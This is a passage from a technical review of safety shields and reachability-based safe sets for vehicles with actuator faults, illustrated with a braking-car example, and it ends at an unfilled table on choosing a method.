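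The calculation assumes no adversarial disturbance, so an aircraft near the edge of its envelope might not be able to return in a gust. It also ignores stall and assumes that the damage doesn't change the aircraft's mass or balance. Zhang computes separate envelopes for pitching and for rolling and yawing to keep the grids small. This separation is less accurate when one wing is damaged, because raising the nose then also makes the aircraft roll.

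Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Database-Driven Safe Flight-Envelope Protection for Impaired Aircraft*, connected the database to a fault detector and a flight controller in a simulation of a Cessna Citation, a twin-engine business jet. They based the effects of damage on wind-tunnel measurements by NASA. After a fault, the system works as follows:

1. It compares the measured moments on the aircraft with those its model predicts. When the averaged error passes a threshold, it starts to re-estimate the model.
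2. It estimates a few aerodynamic coefficients by recursive least squares, which updates a fit with each new measurement. For rudder damage, these are the yawing moment produced by the rudder and the one produced by sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side.
3. A neural network assigns the coefficients to a damage class, such as the loss of 30%, 40% or 50% of the rudder's tip.
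4. The system retrieves the envelope for that class and the current flight condition.
5. It limits the pilot's or autopilot's commands to this envelope before the flight controller turns them into movements of the control surfaces.

The controller uses measured accelerations in place of much of the aerodynamic model, so it is less sensitive to damage. Its commands are still limited because each control surface can only produce so much. The classifier needs at least 50 settled samples to declare a damage class. At 100 samples per second this takes half a second, although Zhang and colleagues give the time as 50 s.

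A damaged rudder may produce no measurable error until it moves, just as weak brakes may go unnoticed until the car brakes. The system may therefore have to command small sideslip manoeuvres to identify the damage. Zhang and colleagues limit these manoeuvres to 2° in either direction, based on the stored envelope for the worst rudder damage from which the aircraft can still recover. The system in effect starts with a worst-case set and relaxes it once it has identified the damage.

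In one simulation, the aircraft lost half of its rudder tip at 15 s, and the autopilot then commanded increasing sideslip. With the old envelope, the rudder reached its limit, and the aircraft did not regain directional control until after 42 s, more than 10 s after the command was reduced. With the retrieved envelope, the system restricted the command and the rudder stayed within its limits.

Losing half of the left wing's tip was more dangerous. The remaining aileron, the surface that controls roll, had to deflect by about 25° just to keep the aircraft level, which left 13° for everything else. When the aircraft raised its nose, the right wing gained more lift than the left one. At an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) of about 5.5°, the aileron reached its limit and the aircraft began to roll out of control. The retrieved envelope limited the angle of attack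 to about 5.2°, and the aircraft stayed under control.

That leaves a margin of only about 0.3°, and the limit applies to the command, so a gust or an overshoot could still carry the aircraft past the boundary. Zhang and colleagues show individual flights and do not measure how often the protection fails when the classifier picks the wrong class. In Zhang's earlier tests, classification errors became more frequent with noisier measurements.

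A third simulation combined the two faults, with the wing damage at 5 s and the rudder damage at 15 s. Updating only the angle-of-attack limit was no longer enough. The rudder and aileron both reached their limits, and the aircraft rolled beyond recovery. It stayed under control when the system retrieved an envelope computed for both faults together.

The database therefore needs entries for combinations of faults. If each component can be undamaged or at one of three damage levels, two components give 16 combinations and four give 256. Each combination needs envelopes for many flight conditions. The database may have no suitable entry for an unexpected fault.

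### Interpolating between stored envelopes

Interpolation reduces the number of envelopes that must be stored. Zhang treats two stored envelopes as outlines in a plane, matches points on one with points on the other, and joins each pair with a straight line. To estimate the envelope for intermediate damage, the method takes a point part of the way along each line. For envelopes with more than two variables, it fixes all but two and works with two-dimensional slices. Zhang found the interpolated envelopes highly accurate when compared with envelopes computed directly on a grid.

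A shield needs an inner approximation, a set that lies entirely within the true safe set. A method that is accurate in such tests can still make small errors that put part of its estimate outside the true boundary, so accuracy alone does not make it sound. The method matches outlines by their shapes, which do not determine how the boundary moves between two levels of damage.

The braking car shows how much the matching matters. Suppose the database holds safe sets for a car at normal mass and at double mass, both with the same braking force, and the car's mass is now 1.5 times normal. At 20 m/s, the two stored stopping distances are 25 m and 50 m. Their midpoint, 37.5 m, is the exact stopping distance for the car's current mass.

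But the designer could also match points with equal gaps. At a gap of 50 m, the stored limits on speed are 28.3 m/s and 20 m/s, and their midpoint is 24.1 m/s. The car needs 54.6 m to stop from that speed, so this interpolation would cause a crash even though both stored sets are exact.

If the designer has proved that the safe set always shrinks as damage grows, the shield can safely use the stored set for the next worse level of damage. An aircraft that has lost 45% of its rudder tip would then use the 50% entry. Without that proof, the shield can interpolate between stored sets, but the result needs a separate check, such as a forward reachable set that covers the whole range of possible damage. The check takes extra time, which reduces the advantage of looking the set up.

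### The fault parameter as a constant state

A value function can cover parameter values between database entries if the solver treats the fault parameter as another state variable. Borquez and colleagues give this parameter, β, the dynamics β′ = 0, so it stays constant over the horizon. The solver then computes *V*(*x*, *t*, β) for all parameter values together. During operation, the shield inserts the current β and immediately gets a new boundary and safe control.

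Each parameter would add a dimension to a grid, so Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network instead. For a pursuit problem with three state variables and one parameter, training took 75 minutes on one graphics processor, hardly longer than for a fixed parameter. Their largest example had nine state variables and three parameters. Like the other neural methods, theirs comes with no formal guarantee for the result.

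In the pursuit problem, two vehicles each move at 0.75 m/s and collide if they come within 0.25 m of each other. The evader's goal is to travel north, while the pursuer's is to hit it. The pursuer can turn at up to 3 rad/s and the healthy evader at up to 5 rad/s. A simulated fault cuts the evader's limit to 2.5 rad/s, below the pursuer's.

The vehicles are so close when the fault occurs that the evader is immediately inside the new unsafe set. No control can guarantee its escape while the fault lasts. With the updated value function, the evader stops heading north and uses the best avoidance control, which delays the collision. When the simulation then repairs the fault, the evader is just outside the unsafe set for a healthy vehicle, and it narrowly escapes.

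The evader with the old value function keeps heading north until it reaches the boundary for a healthy vehicle. When the repair comes, the evader is in a state from which even a healthy one cannot be sure to escape, and it collides. The evader with the updated controller survives partly because the repair comes in time. This single comparison shows that a value function can still pick a useful action outside the safe set, but not that an instant update can save a vehicle with permanent damage.

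Treating the parameter β as constant underestimates the stopping distance when the damage keeps growing. If the car has 60% of its braking force left and loses another two percentage points every second, it needs about 43.8 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the safe set computed for a constant 60% allows only 41.7 m. A designer could correct this by letting β fall at a bounded rate and treating that rate as a disturbance.

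### Friction as an input on a full-size car

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, applied this idea to a real car. Their value function takes eight state variables as inputs, including the car's position on the track, its speed, its steering angle and how far it is sliding sideways. It also takes the shape of the track ahead, the strength of the assumed disturbance and the friction coefficient μ, which measures how well the tyres grip the road.

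The safety margin is the distance from the car's centre of gravity to the nearer edge of the track. Friction changes the largest sideways force that the tyres can produce:

*F*_y,max = √((μ*F*_z)² − 0.99*F*_x²),

where *F*_z is the load on the tyres and *F*_x the force used for braking or accelerating. A car that brakes hard therefore has less grip left for turning. With lower friction, it must slow down earlier before a bend.

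At each control step, the filter tests 129 candidate commands against a barrier condition on *V* and applies the acceptable one closest to the proposed command. If none is acceptable, a recovery policy trained together with the value function takes over.

To test the filter in simulation, Sahin and colleagues gave it a racing controller that they had deliberately tuned to drive too fast, so that without the filter it left the track in every run. They varied the true friction and the friction given to the filter independently between 0.52 and 1.32, with 30 runs for each of the 81 combinations. Some of the results were:

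| True friction | Friction given to the filter | Runs that left the track |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.92 | 0.72 | 40% |
| 0.92 | 1.12 | 43% |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0% |
| 0.72 | 0.52 | 17% |
| 0.72 | 0.92 | 73% |

With the correct friction value, the car stayed on the track in every run. Zero failures in 30 runs is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 10% for any one combination, although the result was the same at all nine friction levels. The filter tolerated friction errors of about 0.10 in either direction. With an error of 0.30 at a true friction of 0.92, about 90% of runs failed.

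The difference between 40% and 43% is a single run, so overestimating and underestimating the friction were about equally bad at a friction of 0.92. On the more slippery surface, overestimating was clearly worse, because the filter assumed more grip than the car had and intervened too little. Across the whole test, interventions fell from 92% of control steps at the most pessimistic setting to 60% at the most optimistic.

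A fault detector with typical noise could easily have a larger error than this filter tolerates. An error of 0.10 at a friction of 0.92 is 11%, and the braking data in the previous section could at best narrow the remaining braking force to 0.44–0.56, which is ±12%. Friction and braking force are not directly comparable, however.

Sahin and colleagues also trained a value function for a friction of 0.92 alone. With it, every run on familiar tracks failed at frictions of 0.4 and 0.6, and between a third and just over half failed at 1.2 to 2.0. The function with friction as an input had no failures over the same range, and it did equally well on tracks missing from its training data. This single network was at most 2% slower on the familiar tracks than functions trained separately for each friction level.

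They then installed the filter in a full-size electric car on a dry test area. A professional driver tried to leave the marked corridor, and the filter changed the driver's commands 84% of the time. The car reached 20.8 m/s, and the 99th percentile of its acceleration was 0.99 g, close to the limit of its tyres. Its centre of gravity never left the corridor, but this criterion does not cover the wheels.

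The driver repeated the test with the filter set to frictions of 0.80, 0.85, 0.92 and 1.00, on a surface with an estimated friction of 0.92. The car stayed in the corridor each time. These settings all lie within the range that caused no failures in simulation. Sahin and colleagues did not test the car at settings of 0.72 and 1.12, where simulated failures begin. The filter also kept the car in the corridor when a conventional autonomous racing controller drove it.

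The car stayed in the corridor even though its measured acceleration limits differed from the model's by up to 3.22 m/s² in some directions. This suggests some robustness to model errors. But Sahin and colleagues call the learned set "uncertified" because no proof bounds the network's errors.

Friction is also an imperfect substitute for a fault, because in the model it affects all the tyres alike, whereas a brake that fails on one wheel also turns the car to one side. Neither controller was a learned policy. The researchers set the friction value by hand, and the surface did not change during the hardware tests. The experiments show that a prepared value function can run on a real car near its limits, but they do not test a sudden fault or its detection.

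### Why a pessimistic estimate can fail

The failures with underestimated friction are the more surprising result, because underestimating brake strength always makes a braking car safer. A car on a track, however, can run off either side, and a steering command that would be cautious on a slippery road can turn it too sharply when the tyres grip well.

Suppose a car must move 2 m sideways within one second to avoid an obstacle, and the edge of the road is 3 m away. The car needs a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s². If the shield wrongly assumes that the steering has lost half its effect, it commands twice as much steering as needed. The car then accelerates sideways at 8 m/s², moves 4 m in that second and leaves the road.

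A real filter measures the state again at every step and can correct part of this error. But the steering in Sahin and colleagues' car takes time to turn back. A pessimistic value function also rejects more commands, so the recovery policy probably takes over more often. That policy commands the extremes of the control limits and is computed for less grip than the car has. Both effects may contribute to the failures, although the experiments do not separate them.

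Sahin and colleagues also tried a more cautious filter that uses the lowest value over a 10% band of friction on either side of the estimate:

*V*_min(*x*) = min over μ in the band of *V*(*x*, μ).

This filter treats a state as safe only if it belongs to the safe set for every friction in the band. It had no failures, but on unfamiliar tracks it was 3% slower than the ordinary filter at a friction of 0.92 and 8% slower at 0.6. The ordinary filter also had no failures when given the correct friction. Because these runs used the correct friction, they do not show whether checking the whole band helps when the estimate is wrong.

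In general, the minimum does not guarantee safety, because the resulting set need not be control invariant. The safe actions for different friction values may conflict, and the vehicle has to choose one action without knowing which value is correct.

For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches an obstacle in the middle of a wide road and must move 2 m to either side to pass it. The car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², so the swerve takes one second and leaves no grip for braking. From 20 m away, the car can just pass the obstacle but can no longer stop before it, because stopping takes 25 m.

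Suppose a fault lets the car steer only to the right, or only to the left, and the shield has no information about which. A car that can turn right is safe at 20 m, and so is a car that can turn left. The state therefore belongs to both safe sets, and the pointwise minimum classifies it as safe.

But no action keeps the car in both sets. If the shield steers right and the steering works only to the left, the car goes straight. After 0.1 s it has 0.9 s left, in which it can move only 1.6 m sideways, so it hits the obstacle. Steering left fails in the same way if the steering works only to the right. Even if the shield steers in the direction that works, the car leaves the other safe set as soon as it begins to turn.

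The remedy is to include the uncertainty in the game. At each step the solver must find one action that works for every fault still considered possible, rather than finding the best action for each fault and then combining the results. In this example the car must brake, since only braking works under both faults, and the required gap rises to 25 m. The solver could take the lower and upper limits of the fault parameter as inputs, so that the safe set would grow as the detector narrowed these limits. This requires one more input than a single estimate, but it protects the vehicle whenever the true value lies within the limits.

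### Safety proofs with symbolic parameters

Such limits can also appear as symbols in a mathematical proof. In the method that Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, an engineer describes a vehicle and its shield in a formal language, then proves with computer assistance that the shield is safe for every permitted value of the symbols. The vehicle only has to replace the symbols with numbers while it runs, so it needs neither a grid nor a neural network for its safe set.

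One of their examples is a train that must stop before a point *e*. The train is at position *x* with speed *v*, and its strongest braking command is *B*. A command *u* produces an actual acceleration of θ*u* + φ, where θ is the unknown effectiveness of the command and φ is an unknown constant push. If θ is at least θ_lo and φ at most φ_hi, the train can always brake at

*b* = θ_lo*B* − φ_hi.

As long as *b* is positive, the train is safe if *x* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *e*. The proof must show that the shield preserves this condition from one control step to the next. Before letting the train accelerate, the shield checks that the train could still stop in time after a full control interval at the highest acceleration the bounds allow.

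The same formula works for the car. With *B* = 8 m/s² and φ_hi = 0.5 m/s², a lower bound of 0.39 on the braking effectiveness gives a stopping distance of 76 m from 20 m/s. When better data raise the bound to 0.44, the distance falls to 66 m, and the engineer does not need a new proof.

The bounds come from noisy measurements. If the train gives two different commands and measures its acceleration each time, dividing the difference in acceleration by the difference in command gives an estimate of θ, because the unknown push φ cancels out. The shield then subtracts a margin for noise, chosen so that the resulting lower bound has at most a small probability ε of being wrong.

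For the car, suppose each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and the commands are 0 and 8 m/s². With ε = 10⁻⁸, a single pair of measurements requires a margin of about 0.50 on θ, which is useless when the true value is 0.5. Averaging 100 independent pairs reduces the margin to 0.05. The car has to brake to collect these data, so testing weak brakes in time is still difficult.

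Every statistical inference uses part of a total safety budget. Once the budget is used up, the shield keeps its last bounds and can no longer update them. Feng and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, the probability that a run is unsafe is at most the budget. The agent may learn when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it must make these choices without seeing the measurements' values. Otherwise it could keep the favourable measurements and discard the rest, which would invalidate the probabilities. For the same reason, it cannot reuse a measurement in a later control step.

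Unlike the aircraft and racing experiments, these tests used policies trained by reinforcement learning. In four simulated tasks, agents with the shield never crashed during training or testing. On one set of varied train tracks, an agent without a shield crashed about 100 times during training. It earned an average return of 10.0, compared with 9.1 under the adaptive shield and 5.8 under a shield that never updated its bounds. The adaptive shield therefore kept most of the return that the fixed, cautious shield lost, and it added less than 15% to training time.

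Building the model and the proof takes work. For the four tasks, the software produced 32 statements to prove, of which 27 needed little or no human help. An experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. However, the models were simple, and an aircraft with damaged wings would be much harder to describe and reason about.

The theorem also seems not to cover a sudden fault, because it treats θ as constant and the shield only tightens its bounds. If the shield has raised its lower bound on braking effectiveness to 0.95 and a fault then reduces the actual value to 0.5, the shield still requires 26 m at 20 m/s, ignoring φ, although the car now needs 50 m. New measurements cannot correct this because the shield rejects any looser bound.

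The method might suit gradual faults better. In another train example, the slope of the track changes with position, but no faster than a known rate. The shield loosens its bound on the slope as the train moves and tightens it when a new measurement arrives. If brake damage grows at a limited rate, a similar rule could loosen the bound on braking effectiveness over time, but the proof would also have to allow for further damage while the car is stopping.

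A part that breaks suddenly has no such limit. The vehicle would need a separate detector to reset the bounds, and the guarantee would resume only if the vehicle was in a state that is safe under the new bounds.

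## Recomputing the safe set after the fault

Precomputed safe sets cover only the faults their designers foresaw. For any other fault, the vehicle has to compute a new safe set while moving. The quickest method corrects a stored forward reachable set with a formula. Slower methods refine the old value function or first learn the unexplained forces from flight data.

### What the vehicle can do in the meantime

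Suppose the car's braking force halves when it is 60 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the new safe set takes 2 s to compute. The car can now brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop and has 10 m to spare. If the old shield lets it hold its speed during the computation, it will be 20 m from the obstacle when the new set is ready, too late to stop. If it brakes at 4 m/s² as soon as the fault occurs, it will be 28 m away at 12 m/s and need 18 m to stop. It will still have its 10 m margin, and the policy can take over again under the new shield.

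This works because full braking is the car's best response to any brake fault. An aircraft with a damaged wing may have no such command and may have to rely on a stored worst-case envelope until a better safe set has been computed.

### Bounding how far the damage can move the vehicle

*Online Guaranteed Reachable Set Approximation for Systems with Changed Dynamics* (El-Kebir, Pirosmanishvili and Ornik, 2022) starts from a forward reachable set computed for the healthy vehicle. It bounds how far the damaged vehicle's trajectory can drift from the healthy vehicle's when both start in the same state, and adjusts the set by that bound.

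If a fault reduces the car's maximum braking deceleration by up to 4 m/s², its speed after *t* seconds differs from the healthy car's by at most 4*t* m/s, and its position by at most 2*t*² m. For example, from 20 m/s and a gap of 40 m, one second of full braking brings the healthy car to 12 m/s with 24 m left, and the damaged car to 16 m/s with 22 m left.

The general bound requires three pieces of information:

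- ε, the largest distance between a healthy control input and the nearest one that the damaged actuators can still produce
- γ(*t*), a limit on how much the dynamics themselves have changed, valid for every state and control
- a limit on how quickly an existing deviation can grow

For each state variable *i*, the third limit has the form *a*ᵢ(*t*) *w*ᵢ(|*x̃*ᵢ|, ε) + *b*ᵢ(*t*), where *x̃*ᵢ is the deviation in that variable and *b*ᵢ includes γ. The deviation then satisfies

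|*x̃*ᵢ(*t*)| ≤ ηᵢ(*t*) = *G*ᵢ⁻¹[ *G*ᵢ(∫*b*ᵢ) + ∫*a*ᵢ ], with *G*ᵢ(*r*) = ∫ d*s*/*w*ᵢ(*s*, ε).

If *a* and *b* are constant and *w* is the size of the deviation, this becomes η = *bt* e^(*at*). The factor *bt* is the deviation that the fault causes directly, and the exponential accounts for its growth. Engineers can derive the growth limit during design, but the vehicle must get ε and γ from its fault detector.

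Removing everything within η of the stored set's boundary gives an inner approximation of what the damaged vehicle can reach. Inflating the stored set gives an outer approximation. For the outer approximation, El-Kebir and colleagues use a larger bound, equal to ε plus twice the largest control input. If a car has only lost braking force, the stored set needs no inflation, because the healthy car could already reach every state that the damaged one can.

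El-Kebir and colleagues state that the inner approximation is valid for any connected set, even a non-convex one. The claim is sound for convex sets, but the proof appears to have a gap for non-convex ones, because it relies only on the two sets being connected and close together. For example, a disc with a pinhole in its centre is connected and very close to the full disc, but if the full disc is shrunk, it still covers the pinhole.

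Their main example is a 45 m ship sailing at 5 m/s, whose rudder range falls from ±25° to ±20°. They computed its possible headings and turning rates after 0.5, 1 and 3 s, and found that the inner approximation lost little quality over time. A rough calculation for 3 s shows why. The healthy ship's turning rate can lie up to about 0.43°/s on either side of a middle value. Subtracting the deviation bound of about 0.1°/s leaves ±0.32°/s, close to the ±0.34°/s that the damaged ship can actually achieve.

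The approximation was much worse when the ship also slowed by 5%. The reachable set then shifted as well as shrank, and the method has to trim every side of the old set to allow for a shift in one direction. The calculation for this case also uses the lowest turning rate in the set, but a valid limit on the change in dynamics needs the highest.

Trimming every side also removes too much of the braking car's set. One second after starting at 20 m/s, the healthy car can be travelling at 12 to 20 m/s and the damaged one at 16 to 20 m/s. Removing 4 m/s from both ends of the healthy range leaves the single speed 16 m/s, and trimming speed and position together leaves nothing. The method therefore suits small losses of control authority. In a five-variable test system that had lost 10% of its control range, the trimmed set covered 58% to 88% of the true extent along each axis after 0.25 s.

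That test used a separate deviation limit for each variable. A single limit for all five covered only 19% to 53%, because the variable with the largest deviation determined how much the method trimmed from the others. In systems with a suitable structure, the computation needed for the separate limits grows only linearly with the number of variables. An ordinary solver still has to compute the healthy reachable set, so El-Kebir and colleagues kept their examples small.

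### From reachable states to a safe set

These corrections produce forward reachable sets, which a shield cannot use directly as safe sets. An inner approximation shows where the damaged vehicle can go, but not whether it would stay safe on the way there or afterwards.

An outer approximation can rule out a collision only within its time horizon. Suppose the shield has stored a full-braking plan for a car travelling at 20 m/s, 40 m from an obstacle. The healthy car would stop after 2.5 s with 15 m left. The lost braking can add up to 12.5 m of travel in that time, so the inflated set still ends 2.5 m short of the obstacle and passes a collision check. But at the end of the plan the damaged car may still be moving at 10 m/s, and it would need another 12.5 m to stop.

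As with any forward computation, the inflated sets must therefore avoid the failure set throughout the plan and end inside a control invariant set, which here must be valid for the damaged vehicle. For the car, the plan must extend to 5 s, by which time even the damaged car has stopped. This plan needs 50 m, so the shield rejects it at 40 m. The starting states that pass both tests form an inner approximation of the new safe set.

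The deviation bound does not give this final set, so someone must show separately that a damaged aircraft can still hold a steady turn or level flight.

### When the vehicle knows only its present behaviour

After severe damage, the vehicle may be unable to bound ε and γ at all. In *Guaranteed Reachability for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Ornik (2019) considers a pilot who must choose an airport that a damaged aircraft can certainly reach. He assumes the pilot knows how the aircraft responds to its controls in its present state and how quickly that response can change from one state to another.

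Ornik computes from this knowledge the velocities (rates of change of the state) that every model consistent with it could produce. The range of these guaranteed velocities shrinks with distance from the present state. Any destination reachable using only these velocities is reachable whatever the aircraft's true dynamics are.

The same reasoning applies to the car's speed. Suppose the car measures a maximum deceleration of 4 m/s² at 20 m/s, and this figure can change by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s change in speed. The guaranteed deceleration then falls from 4 m/s² to 2 m/s² as the car slows to a stop, and the guaranteed stopping distance is 61 m, compared with 50 m if the deceleration stayed at 4 m/s².

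Ornik's main result assumes at least as many independent controls as state variables, which the full car model does not satisfy because the brakes cannot change the gap directly. Like the deviation bound, the method finds states that the vehicle can reach but does not check that the vehicle avoids failure on the way.

### Refining the old value function

When the detector supplies a new model, the vehicle can solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation again, using the old value function as a warm start. *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proves that the converged solution never overestimates the true value, whatever the initial guess. It also proves that the converged solution is exact if the initial guess is nowhere below the true value.

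A fault that only removes control authority meets the second condition, because the old value function overestimates safety. A repair does not meet it, because the old function may then underestimate safety, and the computation can converge to a safe set smaller than necessary.

The same optimism is dangerous before convergence. Each row of the table gives the gap that the partly updated value function requires at 20 m/s after the car's braking falls from 8 to 4 m/s².

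| Look-ahead with the damaged brakes | Starting from the old value function | Starting from the margin to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 0 m |
| 1 s | 34 m | 18 m |
| 2 s | 41 m | 32 m |
| 3 s | 46 m | 42 m |
| 4 s | 49 m | 48 m |
| 5 s | 50 m | 50 m |

The warm start halves the error at every stage, but both computations need the full 5 s of look-ahead to become exact, and neither result is safe to use before then. Herbert and colleagues found the warm start 1.6 times faster than a fresh start in their examples, which included a ten-variable quadcopter model whose mass and disturbances changed. A grid can handle that many variables only if the model splits into smaller parts.

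Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, run such updates while the robot moves. Their shield applies a barrier condition to the latest available value function. The first of their three algorithms, refineCBF, updates every grid point with

*V*_new(*x*) = min{ ℓ(*x*), *V*(*x*) + Δ max over *u* of min over *w* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) },

where Δ is the look-ahead added by each update. The value can rise or fall, so the safe set can grow where the old one was too cautious.

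SafeAdapt-refineCBF has two phases. In the first, it only allows the value to fall, until the remaining set is control invariant. It then switches to the ordinary update and lets the set grow again. Tonkens and colleagues prove that the set stays control invariant as it grows, as long as the model does not change again. If the vehicle loses control authority, the algorithm returns to the first phase.

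HJ-Patch also only lets the value fall, but it updates just the points near the boundary of the safe set. If the best control can keep the value from falling at a point, the algorithm drops that point from its list of points to update. If the value falls, it keeps the point and adds its neighbours. The result is the largest control invariant set inside the original one, so it cannot grow beyond the original set even after a repair.

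### What holds before convergence

If the updates converge, all three algorithms give a safe set, up to the grid's numerical error, but their guarantees during the updates differ. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022), which introduced refineCBF, claimed that each update would either preserve safety or make an unsafe set less unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues now say that refineCBF does not guarantee this, because its safe set can temporarily expand into unsafe states.

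With SafeAdapt-refineCBF and HJ-Patch, the number of unsafe states that the shield accepts never increases from one update to the next, but this does not guarantee that the vehicle stays safe. After one second of look-ahead, for example, the car's shield requires 34 m instead of 25 m, but the car needs 50 m. The vehicle may also already be in a state that the next update will remove from the safe set. Tonkens and colleagues suggest steering towards the nearest state in the current safe set, or tightening the barrier condition according to how fast the value is falling, although the actuators may be unable to meet the tighter condition.

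A partly updated value is also useful to a shield because, if it is still positive at a state after *T* seconds of look-ahead, some control can keep the vehicle out of the failure set for at least *T* seconds. This may be enough time to finish the computation, provided that each second of computation adds more than one second of look-ahead.

In the hardware tests, recomputing the safe set was slower than real time. Each update added 0.1 s of look-ahead, and the computer completed 2 to 5 updates per second. At that rate, the 5 s of look-ahead in the car example would take 10 to 25 s to compute, and a car at 20 m/s would travel 200 to 500 m in that time. The car's two-variable grid would update much faster than the four-variable grids in the tests, but the grid for a model that also includes steering would not.

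### Tests with new obstacles and wind

Tonkens and colleagues first simulated a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which discovered obstacles with a limited-range sensor. The model's four state variables were two position coordinates, speed and heading. The shield acted 50 times per second, while the value function updated one to three times per second. Recomputing the value function from scratch was too slow to prevent collisions. RefineCBF was fast enough on a graphics processor but not on an ordinary one. HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and kept the robot safe in 9 of 10 runs. Tonkens and colleagues suspect a communication delay caused the one failure.

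The hardware tests compared refineCBF with a version that ignored changes after the start:

| Vehicle and change | With online changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Jackal, a block falls across its path | avoided the block | hit the block |
| Quadcopter, a hidden obstacle appears | 10 of 10 flights safe | 0 of 10 |
| Quadcopter, a fan blows across a narrow passage | 9 of 10 flights safe | 0 of 10 |

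The Jackal result was consistent over five trials. In the second test, the value function converged again in less than 2 s. The third test used SafeAdapt-refineCBF and had one failure in ten flights, which the authors attribute to uneven airflow. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39%.

None of these tests involved a damaged actuator. The algorithms accept a reduced set of controls, so they could in principle handle such a fault, but the measured recovery times may not apply. A new obstacle changes the safe set mainly near the obstacle, whereas weak brakes move the boundary at every speed and around every obstacle. HJ-Patch loses much of its advantage in that case because it must put the entire boundary back on its list of states to update.

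The experiments also avoided having to identify the new model. The researchers had fitted the wind limits for different fan speeds before the flights, and a simulated flow sensor detected the wind. A motion-capture system measured the vehicle's position, and the researchers simulated the vehicle's other sensors. The calculations ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, and the online updates used at most four state variables.

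### Learning the disturbance from flight data

If the vehicle has no model of the damage, it can treat the difference between predicted and measured motion as a disturbance. Fisac and colleagues write the dynamics as

*x*′ = *g*(*x*, *u*) + *h*(*d*(*x*)),

where *g* and *h* are known and *d*(*x*) is an unknown function of the state. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation at every point, learns *d* from flight data. For 95% confidence, the bound extends about two standard deviations to either side of the estimate. The solver then computes a safe set against every disturbance within this bound.

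Suppose the estimated loss of deceleration is 1 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s² at all speeds up to 20 m/s. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.4 m/s², so the shield assumes a deceleration of 6.6 m/s² and requires 30.3 m to stop from 20 m/s. At much higher speeds, where the car has no data, the standard deviation might be 1 m/s², and the shield could then assume only 5 m/s².

The 95% applies to one state at a time. If the vehicle crosses 20 regions in which the errors are independent, the probability that the bound holds in all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Errors at nearby states are usually positively correlated, so the true figure should be higher, but the single-state bound is not enough to calculate it. Feng and colleagues' shield avoids this problem by using a single safety budget for the whole run.

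The probability also depends on whether the statistical model suits the disturbance, for instance in its assumptions about how smoothly the disturbance varies. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the vehicle observes its full state and that the disturbance depends only on that state. A sudden fault violates the second assumption. Data from before the fault then describe the wrong function, and the Gaussian process can give wrong predictions with low uncertainty until the vehicle discards those data.

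In their equation, the disturbance also does not depend on the control. This does not suit weak brakes, because their error grows with the command. Fisac and colleagues say that their theory can be adapted to disturbances that depend on the control. The Gaussian process would then need the command as an input.

Their online check gives some protection while the solver works. If the present disturbance lies inside its bound, the model stays valid for at least

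Δ*t* = (distance from the disturbance to the edge of its bound) / ((*L*_d + *L*_D) *C*_f),

where *L*_d and *L*_D limit how quickly the disturbance and its bound change from state to state, and *C*_f limits how fast the state changes. If the disturbance is 0.5 m/s² inside the bound and this distance can shrink by at most 1 m/s² per second, the model is valid for another half second. The shield can take over before the time runs out. The formula gives no warning of a part that breaks suddenly.

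The other limitation is computing time, which was about 2 s per recomputation in the quadrotor flights. Herbert and colleagues later added warm starts, which shorten the recomputation but do not strengthen the probability claim.

### Safety filters for adaptive controllers

An adaptive controller changes its own gains to compensate for a fault, without first identifying a complete new model. While it adapts, the vehicle may stray from its intended path. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) handles this with a reference model, a simulated vehicle whose dynamics are known exactly. The safety filter keeps the reference model away from obstacles, and the adaptive controller makes the real vehicle follow it.

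If *h* is the safety margin, *L*₁ limits how quickly it changes with the state, and *e* is the difference between the real and simulated states, then

*h*(real) ≥ *h*(simulated) − *L*₁‖*e*‖.

If the margin is a distance and the real vehicle may be 2 m from the simulated one, the simulated vehicle must keep an extra 2 m of clearance. The full condition also limits how fast the margin may shrink and allows for errors in the controller's gains. The extra caution decreases as tracking improves, but the part that covers gain errors stays because its limits are fixed in advance.

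The real system is linear, with constant but unknown dynamics and actuator effectiveness. Autenrieb and colleagues prove that it stays safe if the vehicle starts in the safe set, the filter's condition always holds, and the designer knows bounds on both the actuator effectiveness and the gain errors. A sudden fault can make the gain errors jump, so these bounds have to cover the damaged vehicle from the start.

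The proof places no limit on the control input. If the brakes work at half strength and the reference model requires 3 m/s², the controller can command 6 m/s². If the reference model requires 8 m/s², the controller would have to command 16 m/s², which the brakes cannot deliver. The reference model must therefore never require more than 4 m/s², which again gives a stopping distance of 50 m.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated quadrotor flight around a spherical obstacle, with errors in the dynamics and the actuator effectiveness. A standard filter and a reference-model filter without the extra margin allowed collisions. Two existing adaptive filters avoided the obstacle but made the path oscillate, and the new filter produced a smoother path.

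The simulation as described does not match the theory. Its safety margin depends only on position, but its controls are accelerations, which do not immediately affect how fast the margin changes. The stated condition therefore cannot determine which way to accelerate. The simulation may have used an extension that the paper does not describe, but the safety theorem as written does not explain the result.

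### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends on the number of state variables, what is known about the fault and how soon the vehicle must act. The times below are rough estimates. Methods that take seconds require a safe temporary action or a cautious stored set while they run.

| State variables | Knowledge of the fault | Available time | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
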